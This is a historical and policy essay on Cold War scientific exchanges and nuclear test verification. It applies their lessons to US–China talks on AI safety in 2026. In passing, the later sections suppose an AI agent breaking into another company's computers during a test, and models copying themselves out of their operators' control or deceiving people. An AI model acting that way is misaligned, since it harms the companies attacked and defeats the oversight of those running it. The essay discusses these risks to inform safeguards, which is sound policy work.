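The losses that are easy to count include the San Diego papers, the eight visas and the withdrawn invitations of 1980. Cornell cancelled an East European engineer's visit that autumn because it thought the Commerce Department's conditions would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor. In a report reprinted by the Congressional Research Service in 1982, the CIA judged more than a third of about 50 IREX proposals a year completely unacceptable. That would mean at least 17 lost visits a year if the State Department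 always agreed, which it did not have to do.

The Pentagon also lost some help with its own research. Major universities declined to join its $225 million programme on very fast integrated circuits because of limits on publication and foreign staff, according to a National Academy study cited by Ackland and Atlas.

The *AAAS Survey* (1986) asked scientific societies whether the government had interfered with their meetings because of foreigners attending. Among those that replied, only four affiliated societies said it had, compared with five of the eight unaffiliated ones. At least three of those five traced their difficulties to one field, composite materials. Too few unaffiliated societies replied to support a general conclusion, but the replies suggest that interference was heavy in a few subjects and rare in most.

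The controls also caused plenty of confusion, though this is harder to measure. In 1983 Physics Today counted 44 activities, in about ten departments and agencies, devoted to studying export controls or carrying them out. The University of Minnesota spent more than two months and some of its lawyers' time on one scholar's case.

The most serious alleged harm was that the controls slowed American science. A Pentagon consultant told Ackland and Atlas that the administration might "kill the baby to keep it from being stolen". William Carey of the AAAS told Congress that intimidation was keeping some of the best scientists from discussing their work at conferences. He was probably right that this happened, since the engineer in San Diego had stayed silent in this way. But nobody counted how many others did the same, or showed that their silence delayed a particular discovery. The evidence for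 the disaster that Bryen said was averted is no better.

### The Heritage Foundation and the universities

The Heritage Foundation thought the controls had not gone far enough. In its January 1986 paper, Phillips warned that the new Geneva agreement could bring back the practices of the 1970s. Late in that decade, nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year came under the bilateral agreements, and the responsible American agencies often failed to obtain the visitors' details in time for a proper review.

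He wanted the Defense Department to review every Soviet participant in a government-funded exchange, and COMEX to be able to overrule the agencies that ran the exchanges. He also argued that the United States should admit Soviet scientists only in proportion to the number of American specialists on Soviet politics who could work freely in the Soviet Union. He had some evidence that firmness worked. IREX had persuaded Moscow to accept more Americans studying contemporary Soviet affairs, perhaps because the State Department had become more selective about visas.

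Harvard put the universities' case in a 1985 report. The Harvard Crimson's *The introduction to the Shattuck Report on government restrictions on academic research* argues that the free exchange of ideas sustains the quality of research, and that the new rules covered subjects unrelated to national security, including research the government had not funded. The report relied on the Corson panel for the scale of the leakage.

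The evidence on conferences and papers mostly supports the universities, because even Soviet officials attributed only a small part of their savings to the meetings they had targeted. Phillips had a stronger case on long stays, because the Soviet accounts do not record know-how. His examples show that Soviet scholars had access to useful subjects, but they do not show that this access did measurable damage. Reviewing every participant would have taken much effort to guard a route that was probably minor.

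Other routes needed the staff more than scientific exchanges did. In 1981 Customs assigned only four agents to catch smuggled high technology, according to a companion piece to Ackland and Atlas's article. A year later there were more than 100, and the Treasury said the operation had stopped over $50 million in illegal sales.

The universities weakened their case by insisting that they could not apply any restrictions. They had agreed in the 1960s to steer some visitors away from sensitive departments, and McGhee was willing to do so for a few days. They had better grounds for refusing to supervise a visitor for months.

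The Corson panel's views on choosing visitors were closer to Phillips's than they appeared in the public argument. The panel wanted the host side to invite at least half the scientists on the interacademy exchange, based on their published work. It also wanted a formal agreement to exclude militarily sensitive fields from IREX, and a right to cancel the interacademy programme if Moscow abused it. Officials could apply all of these rules before a visitor arrived, without asking a professor to watch him afterwards.

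## Exchanges on nuclear test verification and weapon safety

In 1982 the State Department refused a visa to Nikolay Umnov, the robotics specialist whom Stanford had agreed to receive. Six years later the Reagan administration let 45 Soviet specialists work at the Nevada Test Site, where they ran measuring cables down a hole towards an American nuclear bomb. The Nevada visit came much closer to military secrets, but this time both governments wanted to exchange some information, because they were trying to agree on limits to nuclear testing and neither trusted a limit it could not check. Officials therefore had to decide what the visitors should learn and arrange the visit so that they learned little else.

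### Seismic stations near the test sites

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By the mid-1980s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, though both said they would respect the limit. The United States monitored Soviet tests from abroad by measuring their seismic waves, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. In July 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing and said verification would be no obstacle to a complete ban, which Reagan opposed.

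In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that scientists from both countries set up seismic stations around each other's main test sites. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, saw this as a way to "call the bluff of both parties" (Los Angeles Times, *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*). The Academy's vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, signed an agreement six days after the proposal. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Cochran recalled raising about $1 million in three weeks and getting an export licence in just over a week. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan.

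The project was private only on the American side. On the day the first station opened, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a memorandum (CPSU CC, 1986) from officials including the foreign and defence ministers, the minister in charge of building nuclear weapons and a senior KGB officer. The committee put Velikhov in charge and told the Academy to handle all foreign visitors. It also ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, an American participant had already said he strongly suspected, correctly, that Moscow had motives beyond science, but he thought the experiments were worth doing anyway.

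The stations themselves put few secrets at risk. They recorded vibrations and gave no view inside the test site. The scientists' paper, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, explains that they built the stations to the specifications proposed for a new global research network. In 1987 they added better seismometers and a computer from Digital Equipment, whose machines Soviet engineers were already copying.

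The Soviet military mainly wanted to stop the Americans from recording its tests at close range. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the government required the stations to shut down around each explosion. An officer flew in a few days beforehand to see the instruments switched off and sealed, and an official came back the day after so the scientists could restart them. It was hard to get the teams back to the stations, so the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran thought the project could still succeed, because it was meant to show that such stations could catch secret tests. The shutdowns also gave the NRDC formal notice of tests that Moscow had never before announced.

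Even with the shutdowns, a station in Kazakhstan could help the US government estimate the yields of Soviet tests. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves. The rock deep under the Kazakh test site absorbs less of a wave than the rock under Nevada, so from a distance a Soviet test looks bigger than an American test of the same yield. A station in Kazakhstan could help measure this difference by recording American tests, since a wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could use these recordings to correct its estimates of Soviet ones.

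This disclosure helped Moscow. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was campaigning for a test ban, but Evernden and Gerald Marsh (1987) also argued in Physics Today that American officials had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused Moscow of cheating because they had not allowed properly for the geology.

The Soviet scientists had more trouble getting to their stations in the United States. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five of them to choose sites in Nevada. The Reagan administration said they could visit the sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site, watched a nuclear explosion and saw a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yields. The Soviet side refused, so the five got seven days in the country and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. The administration set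 the same conditions for three more seismologists the next year.

These conditions resembled those the State Department had placed on other Soviet visitors, but they could hardly have been meant to protect secrets. The proposed stations were outside the test site, and the government was insisting that the visitors go inside. The government was using their visas to promote CORRTEX. The scientists did not install the first permanent American station, in California, until October 1987.

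### Why Washington wanted a cable beside the bomb

The administration argued that distant seismic measurements were too uncertain. The official estimate was that seismologists could be wrong by a factor of two, meaning that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*).

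CORRTEX measures the shock wave while it is still close to the bomb. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. The explosion destroys the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse travels a shorter distance than the last before it bounces back. The return times show how fast the shock wave is moving.

In Lamb's simplified model, the speed of the rock just behind the shock front is proportional to √(W/R³), where W is the yield and R is the distance from the bomb. Near the bomb, doubling the yield makes the front move up to about 40 percent faster. Farther out, the front slows towards a speed that depends almost entirely on the rock. The cable therefore has to be very close to the bomb, which made the method intrusive. The table compares this method with the two other ways of measuring yield that Lamb describes.

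| Method | What it measures | Access the inspectors need | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves that travel through the earth | None, or stations inside the country for more detail | The geology of the test site |
| Hydrodynamic, such as CORRTEX | The shock wave within metres of the bomb | About ten weeks at the test site | How the host prepares a test, and possibly details of the weapon |
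| Radiochemical | What the nuclear reactions leave behind | Measurements at the site, and perhaps some knowledge of the design | The weapon's design and performance |

Soviet officials preferred seismic methods. In April 1987 they suggested that the two countries try both methods at each other's test sites. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to do so at the Washington summit that December, and the plan became the Joint Verification Experiment. Twenty specialists from each side toured the other's site in January 1988, and the governments signed a 105-page agreement at the Moscow summit in May. American military aircraft carried drilling gear and 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for use at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

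### What visitors could see in 1988

The Soviet team lived at Mercury, the test site's small settlement, and travelled 35 miles into the desert to work. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described the arrangements shortly before the American explosion. An orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could go inside only if invited. Another fence enclosed the cables running to the bomb, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests while Soviet specialists were at the site, and kept the specialists in Mercury during each one.

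Each side could search the other's belongings without restriction. On 17 July Soviet inspectors opened crates that three Americans, a government official and two contractors' employees, had packed at Semipalatinsk, and found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock. American officials called it a misunderstanding, but the State Department said the three would not go back. This was the only incident reported before the first explosion. Whatever the three men intended, soil from a test site can contain traces of earlier explosions. The governments had already exchanged rock cores officially, so the Americans had a legitimate source of information about the geology.

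Lamb identified three ways the measurements might reveal more than the yield. The visitors would see weeks of preparations. They would also have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, because an unusual shape could distort the shock wave. And their cables would pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, from which a specialist could work out sensitive details of the weapon's design and performance.

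The pulse was the hardest of these to deal with, because the cable that measured the shock wave would also act as an antenna. American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorders not to capture the sensitive part of the signal, and Lamb suggested that Washington insist on the same for any Soviet equipment. During the preparations in Nevada, American officials gave the Soviet team an evaluation of a device to block unwanted signals.

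The governments then negotiated a protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that developed these precautions further. It let visitors use the explosion's electromagnetic pulse to mark the moment of detonation, but their cables had to pass through a device that cut off signals unrelated to the yield. The host supplied this device from models both sides had approved, and only the host controlled when it operated.

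The protocol also guarded against hidden sensors. The visiting side had to deliver two identical sets of its main measuring equipment. The host chose one set for the test and could take up to 30 days to inspect the other. If the visitors hid a sensor in only one set, there was an even chance that it would be in the set left for inspection. If they hid one in each, the inspectors would certainly have a set with a sensor, though they still had to find it. For the cables, the host shuffled the two sets together before choosing.

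Other rules limited the data the visitors could collect and keep. The host's staff took the photographs at the visitors' request. After the explosion, the visitors made two identical copies of the data. The host picked one and the visitors kept the other, which was the only data from the recorders they could keep. For a standard test, the protocol limited the bomb's canister to 12 metres long and 3 metres wide, and let the visitors measure only the outside.

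### What the experiment gained

The United States exploded its bomb, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test followed in September. Soviet officials had wanted each country to supply the bomb exploded at the other's test site. The visitors would then have known from its design roughly what yield to expect, and could have checked both methods against that figure. The governments instead agreed that each would explode its own bomb. That left the visitors with no independent figure, so the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield.

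The cable readings at Kearsarge turned out to be doubtful. Lamb, citing press reports, wrote that the Americans expected a yield of about 140 kilotons and that their seismic network gave about that figure. But one of their cable readings was slightly above 150 kilotons and the other slightly above 160. If the true yield was 140 kilotons and the cable method was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department said, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to measure the yield again by radiochemistry. One explosion is a small sample, but the result was awkward for officials who had called seismic methods too unreliable.

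Simpler exchanges of data may have helped as much as the cables. On 28 June the governments had given each other the yields of five past tests, with seismic records and details of the geology. Troy Wade, who ran the American weapons programme at the Department of Energy, said the United States had never seen Soviet yields before. Seismologists can use such figures to calibrate their methods for a particular site. According to Lamb, the best seismic methods could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 at an uncalibrated Soviet site, and by 1.3 once it was calibrated. The State Department also expected CORRTEX to be wrong by a factor of 1.3 there.

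The experiment still helped settle the political dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with leading to the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990. Better relations between the governments made both the experiment and the treaty possible, so it is hard to say how much the measurements alone mattered. But American officials had objected to ratification over verification, and the new protocol addressed this objection by allowing cables, seismic stations and on-site inspections for the larger tests.

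Neither CORRTEX nor the protocol could help much with verifying a complete test ban, because inspectors need to know where a bomb is before they can put a cable beside it. The NRDC's seismic stations were more useful for this purpose. Cochran cited a study in which Evernden and two other seismologists argued that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could detect violations of a one-kiloton limit even if the tester tried to muffle the explosion in a large cavity. The early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with the study's assumptions about background noise and how well the rock carried seismic waves.

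The scientists involved often valued the contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before. This contact might have worried counterintelligence officers, because the fences and sealed recorders could not control what scientists said over dinner. No public evidence shows what either side learned from such conversations.

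### Why these visits were easier to control than a fellowship

Soviet scientists who spent a year in an American laboratory picked up know-how that their hosts could not list beforehand. Soviet visitors to the Nevada test site, by contrast, needed only the yield of the explosion and some supporting facts about the rock, so officials could check whether each instrument and each hour on the site helped to determine the yield.

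Hosts could inspect, replace or seal an instrument, but they had no such control over what a visitor remembered. A cable fitted with a blocking device would not start collecting other information.

The choice of sites also helped protect secrets. The Americans prepared the place where the Soviet team worked, and they set off the Kearsarge explosion only to try out the measuring methods, so the visitors were not watching the development of a new weapon. A university would have to close or rearrange a working laboratory to get the same protection, and the visitor would then lose most of the reason for coming. The atomic energy exchanges of the 1960s had benefited similarly from bargaining over specific installations, though their purpose was broader.

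These precautions required a lot of money and negotiation. The American explosion alone cost $25 million, and the agreement for just two tests ran to 105 pages. No one could have negotiated in such detail over hundreds of visiting scholars. The NRDC project showed that a narrow exchange could be much cheaper if the instruments did not have to go near anything secret. Its instruments were 200 kilometres away, which provided much of the protection that fences and blocking devices provided in Nevada.

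Because the NRDC project was private, American scientists could start before their government agreed with their aims, but they still needed the government's permission to export equipment and bring in colleagues. After the work in Kazakhstan, Cochran and Velikhov led another verification project, the Black Sea Experiment, on detecting nuclear warheads aboard ships, according to Hughes's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*.

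### Locks that were harder to share

Even careful procedures could not always give a rival the information it needed without exposing details of a weapon's design. Radiochemistry is the clearest example among methods of measuring yield, because the same debris can show both the size of an explosion and how the bomb worked. Lamb also warned about tests of directed-energy weapons, which use a nuclear explosion to power a beam. Their canisters and instruments were larger and more complicated, so even their outward appearance could reveal part of the design.

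American officials faced a similar problem with permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Letting Moscow hear about them made sense because locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too, by preventing a Soviet officer from firing a weapon without orders and starting a war that neither government wanted.

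Telling Moscow that a nuclear weapon could be locked with a code carried little risk. Soviet engineers could take the idea from a speech and design a lock to suit their own weapons. Sharing the details was riskier. A good lock has to defeat someone who has captured the weapon and has the time and tools to take it apart, so its designers build it deep into the weapon, where it is hard to bypass. An engineer who explained how the lock worked would also have to reveal something about how the weapon armed and fired, and might even help an enemy unlock a captured American bomb.

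A less direct risk was also that a government that trusted its locks might feel safer sending weapons to more units or keeping more of them ready to fire. The locks would then have reduced the danger of unauthorised use while making the arsenal more useful in a war. Officials therefore could not treat every safety measure as harmless just because its purpose was good, though this does not make it wrong to share the idea.

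The two governments took a more cautious approach in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither had to show the other how its safeguards worked, which protected the designs but left each side relying largely on the other's word.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from American cooperation with Moscow on nuclear weapon locks. Specialists who already know each other can make later cooperation possible, and officials must make sure that help with safety does not also improve a rival's capabilities. These lessons conflict somewhat, because specialists who know each other well can better judge what is safe to say but also have more opportunities to say too much.

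### A standing channel between the academies

The American and Soviet academies had already arranged regular meetings of such specialists. A small group with long experience in security affairs held an exploratory meeting in June 1981, and the first full meeting followed in January 1982. Each academy set up its own Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). By 2004 the two committees had met 30 times, according to the National Research Council.

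The National Academy of Sciences considered these meetings so important that it exempted them when it suspended exchanges over Sakharov's banishment. The meetings were closed to the public, which let participants try out ideas without committing their governments. They required no laboratory visits or foreign equipment, so they offered few of the usual ways for technology to leak.

Protecting secrets in these discussions depended on the participants' judgment. Many of the people best qualified to discuss nuclear weapons would have known things they were not allowed to repeat, and no device could stop them from doing so. But they were senior specialists who knew what was secret, which a graduate student or a host in an engineering department often did not.

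The committees' achievements are harder to show than those of the test-site visits. The National Research Council, part of the American academy, reports that both governments took an interest in the committees' views and conclusions, but it does not trace any treaty provision to them. The committees' most visible achievement in the early 1980s was that they kept meeting while Washington let other scientific agreements with Moscow lapse.

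## What the record implies for scientist exchanges on AI safety

American and Chinese specialists in AI safety hold closed meetings much like those of the Cold War academies' arms-control committees, and in 2026 their governments also began official talks. These specialists study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting outside their operators' control. The officials and organisers who decide what the specialists may discuss face much the same problem as COMEX and the Corson panel did, but the technology develops faster and belongs mostly to private companies.

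### The official talks in late 2026

The United States and China held their first dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that American officials wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. The two sides met in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

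Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Each government published its own text (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The talks therefore have no equivalent of the Lacy–Zarubin Agreement, which both governments signed and which named particular projects.

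Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release.

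Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called more broadly for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

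Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the November round as due. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

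### Unofficial contacts and joint research

Scientists had begun their own talks earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries, who publish joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Like the members of the Cold War committees, they can try out an idea without committing a government to it.

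Other go-betweens include former company engineers and state politicians. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed several of them for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November US–China dialogue on AI might cover. It found them more hopeful than a few months before. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could build trust and a working framework first, since Washington might be slow. The account's government ties give it reasons to stress American goodwill, but its list of likely topics is the most specific available.

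Ordinary joint research involves far more people than either kind of dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most such papers have no foreign co-author. The Soviet academic programmes were tiny by comparison.

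Governments limit this research mainly by controlling who takes part and what equipment they use. Academics may have to assess a partner's military links, check names against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports. Few of these procedures help a researcher judge whether particular safety work would be useful to a rival. Washington also restricts advanced chips, and the Commerce Department tightened those rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

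### Which safety topics rivals might share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 from universities and policy institutes, considered four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It could speed up AI everywhere, including its dangerous uses. It could help the country that is behind catch up. It could expose secrets, for instance when specialists design a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. And it could let one partner do deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

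They concluded that verification (ways for a country to check that another is keeping a promise about its AI) and shared protocols (agreed procedures) might be especially suitable areas for rivals to cooperate. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their conclusion is about where it would be least risky. They also left open whether existing safeguards were adequate.

They also gave reasons why a country might want to share. Some dangers cross borders, and a country that is ahead can sometimes protect itself by sharing a safety technique, as with the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory because it made surprises less likely. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft. The rules for the cables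 at the nuclear test sites similarly let the host control the instrument.

### The case against sharing

The most direct objection is that the United States is safer when it is ahead. Bessent himself said, according to AsiaOne, that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If he is right, narrowing that lead makes the United States less safe, even if it happens through a conversation about safety. In September, Trump similarly said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

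A sceptic could also point out that Chinese scientists, even those who sincerely want to prevent accidents, may have no choice about what they pass on to their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law strengthens the sounder half of Wylie's argument about Soviet visitors, that their government could obtain whatever they learned.

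Bad faith is another problem. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described mistrust, fierce competition and accusations of AI theft as the governments discussed a system for reporting incidents that threaten national security. The other side could not distinguish a government that hid an embarrassing accident from one that had no accident to report. The Soviet side had similarly withheld promised data under the bilateral energy agreement. A sceptic might add that a lack of alerts could give false reassurance.

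The strength of these objections depends on the topic. The American lead is a strong reason not to share any technique that makes models more capable, but a weak reason not to agree on a list of telephone numbers. Bad faith matters less if each side loses little by sending a warning and gains something by receiving one. Sceptics are right, however, that silence on an alert channel is not proof that nothing has happened, and that no government should treat it as evidence of that.

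Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, and another, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the scientists who convene them. Bessent represents a government that wants its companies to win.

### The Corson criteria applied to three topics

In 1982, the Corson panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of the panel's conditions. Companies now do much of the most advanced AI research, and no law requires them to apply this test. The test still helps identify exactly what would be risky to share. The table applies it to three safety topics, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

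| Condition | A common format for incident reports | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Training methods that also make models more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops rapidly, with a short path from science to use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques | No | Yes for some questions and answers, mostly no for procedures | Yes |
| Would give China a significant military benefit soon | No | Possibly, for weapons-related content | Possibly, but hard to show |
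| The United States is the only source, or other sources are equally secure | No | Only for content based on secret knowledge | No for published methods, sometimes yes for a company's own details |
| Result | Unrestricted | Procedures mostly unrestricted, weapons-related content restricted or classified | Published methods unrestricted, some unpublished ones restricted |

**Incident reports.** An agreed format would specify which events to report, how quickly and with what information. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November dialogue to consider all three, and also suggested consequences for a side that failed to report. A blank form of this kind meets none of the four conditions. A weapons designer would learn nothing from it, and engineers in any country could write one.

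If an AI agent broke into another company's computers during a test, a completed report explaining how it got in could give the next attacker usable instructions within hours. The first alert could instead give the time, the kind of system, the harm done, whether the operators had stopped the agent, and whom to call. But the other side may need to know the method to protect itself, especially if the weakness is in software that both countries use. The reporting side could send the technical details later, once the software's makers have repaired the weakness. Computer security researchers already handle many vulnerabilities this way.

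**Tests for dangerous capabilities.** A tester might ask a model to break into a computer network, or to solve problems that someone making a dangerous virus would face. The results depend partly on procedure, such as how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use and how the testers report failures. Researchers publish much of this, so most of it fails the fourth condition. Bessent's "best practices" seem to belong here.

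The questions themselves are more sensitive. A biological test written with secret government knowledge could show a rival which steps American experts consider hardest. If it included the answers, it would be closer to a manual. The Corson panel would probably have wanted officials to consider classifying such a test. Computers often mark cyber tests automatically, so a developer can also use the tasks and scores to train a model to get better at breaking into networks.

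Even a harmless test loses some value when a rival country has the exact questions, because that country's developers can train a model to pass it. But if the two countries use entirely different tests, neither can easily interpret the other's results. They could share the procedure and a few sample questions, while each keeps its full set of questions secret.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a widely used training method. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind people prefer. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of a safety technique that improves performance.

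The method clearly meets the first condition. It also meets the second because it is a production technique for a dual-use technology, much like the "recipes" that worried the panel. The third is harder to judge because a model that follows instructions well would help a military planner, but no more than it would help an accountant. The basic method fails the fourth condition because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 and developers everywhere can use it. A company's unpublished account of how to apply it to a very large model without wasting months could meet that condition, as could a new method that only one laboratory knew.

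The four conditions in the panel's test all concern what the United States could lose. They leave out whether Americans would be better off if the other country used the technique, an omission that matters more for AI safety than it did for microchips. Americans would clearly be better off if a Chinese laboratory adopted a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself out of its operators' control. If a training method makes a model both more obedient and more useful, whether Americans would benefit depends on how much it does each, and researchers may not know this when they first discuss the method.

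### What carries over from the Cold War

Both sides can again expect to gather intelligence from scientific exchanges. Chow reported that in July 2026 former American officials defended the renewed talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument for taking part, but Chinese officials can read it too. A Chinese scientist might fairly wonder who will see an American colleague's notes, as Soviet hosts could have wondered about anyone who spoke to Contact Division. Participants would do better to assume that both governments will hear what they say than to rely on a promise that neither will ask about the discussions.

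Most of the valuable technology will probably leave by routes other than scientist exchanges. In the Soviet records, exchanges accounted for a small share of the technology acquired, compared with espionage and trade. A Chinese company today can buy or rent chips, hire people, study models that others have released, or train its own model on an American model's answers. A two-day meeting on incident reports adds little to what a company can get in these ways.

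Nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the Farewell papers, and the Soviet percentages can't be used to estimate what Chinese visitors take home. Those percentages described weapon designers who mostly wanted hardware and engineering documents. In AI, an unpublished idea may be worth more, so conversation could account for a larger share of the leak. The Cold War evidence is still a reason to look hardest at theft and trade.

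Of the lessons from the Cold War exchanges, choosing topics and sites in advance applies best to AI safety exchanges. Organisers can hold a meeting on AI incidents in a hotel, far from any laboratory, and circulate the agenda beforehand. A safety researcher who spends six months inside a company would be much harder to supervise, because colleagues will discuss whatever they are working on. The Corson panel had the same worry about Soviet scholars who stayed for a year.

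### What is different about AI

Soviet industry usually needed years to turn an acquisition into a weapon, because it also needed factories, instruments and scarce materials. The delay gave American officials time to notice a loss. When the State Department held up Soviet computing visits in 1962, a delay of several years was useful. An AI developer may be able to try a good idea on a small model within a week of hearing it, so officials may no longer have that time. By late 2026 the best models anyone could download were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones, so a remark that saves a Chinese laboratory three months might remove a large part of the American lead.

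The most valuable remark might be about a failure, as Alexander suggested in the Soviet case. A developer who learns that a computing-intensive method does not work on large models can save the time and computing power of trying it. Bessent believed that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he was right, Chinese developers have an unusually strong reason to want methods that do more with less computing power, so an American speaker should be more careful about discussing those methods than about presenting an argument about why models deceive people.

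Chinese laboratories can also absorb what they learn. In 1982 the National Academies panel noted that China was generally thought to have limited capacity to move civilian technology into its military, but that judgement is a poor guide to present-day AI. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made much larger neural networks practical to train and were adopted by researchers around the world. Researchers at a well-funded Chinese AI company are in a very different position from the Soviet returnee who had to persuade a ministry and build his own instruments.

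Chinese researchers' skill makes some controls less useful, however. If researchers in Beijing can work out a method themselves, Americans protect little by refusing to discuss it. These researchers will presumably also have more to teach than most Soviet visitors did.

Company ownership of AI research may make hosts more guarded, but it may also make coordinated intelligence gathering harder to detect. A professor who received a Soviet visitor had little reason to hide unpublished work, while an AI company has trade secrets and competitors, and may guard a training method more closely than any official would ask. But COMEX could see when Soviet requests to different hosts concerned the same subject. If five Chinese delegations asked five American companies about the same unpublished technique, each company might politely decline and give the request no further thought.

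Nuclear safety is a poor guide to safety techniques that also improve the product. A coded lock made a bomb harder to misuse without increasing its yield. Training that makes an AI model more reliable may also make it more attractive to hospitals, banks and armies, so a company can have honest safety reasons to share the training method and strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

### Safeguards that could work now

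Several Cold War safeguards have workable counterparts for AI safety exchanges, and most of these counterparts would not need a new law. The assignments in the last column are suggestions, since the governments have not published arrangements of this kind.

| Cold War safeguard | AI counterpart | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed topics | A written agenda that leaves out unpublished training methods | The Treasury for official talks, the organisers for unofficial ones |
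| Limits on itineraries | Meetings away from the places where staff train models | The organisers and the companies' security staff |
| COMEX's comparison of requests | One office that hears of Chinese approaches to the main companies and universities | The Commerce Department, with advice from the intelligence agencies |
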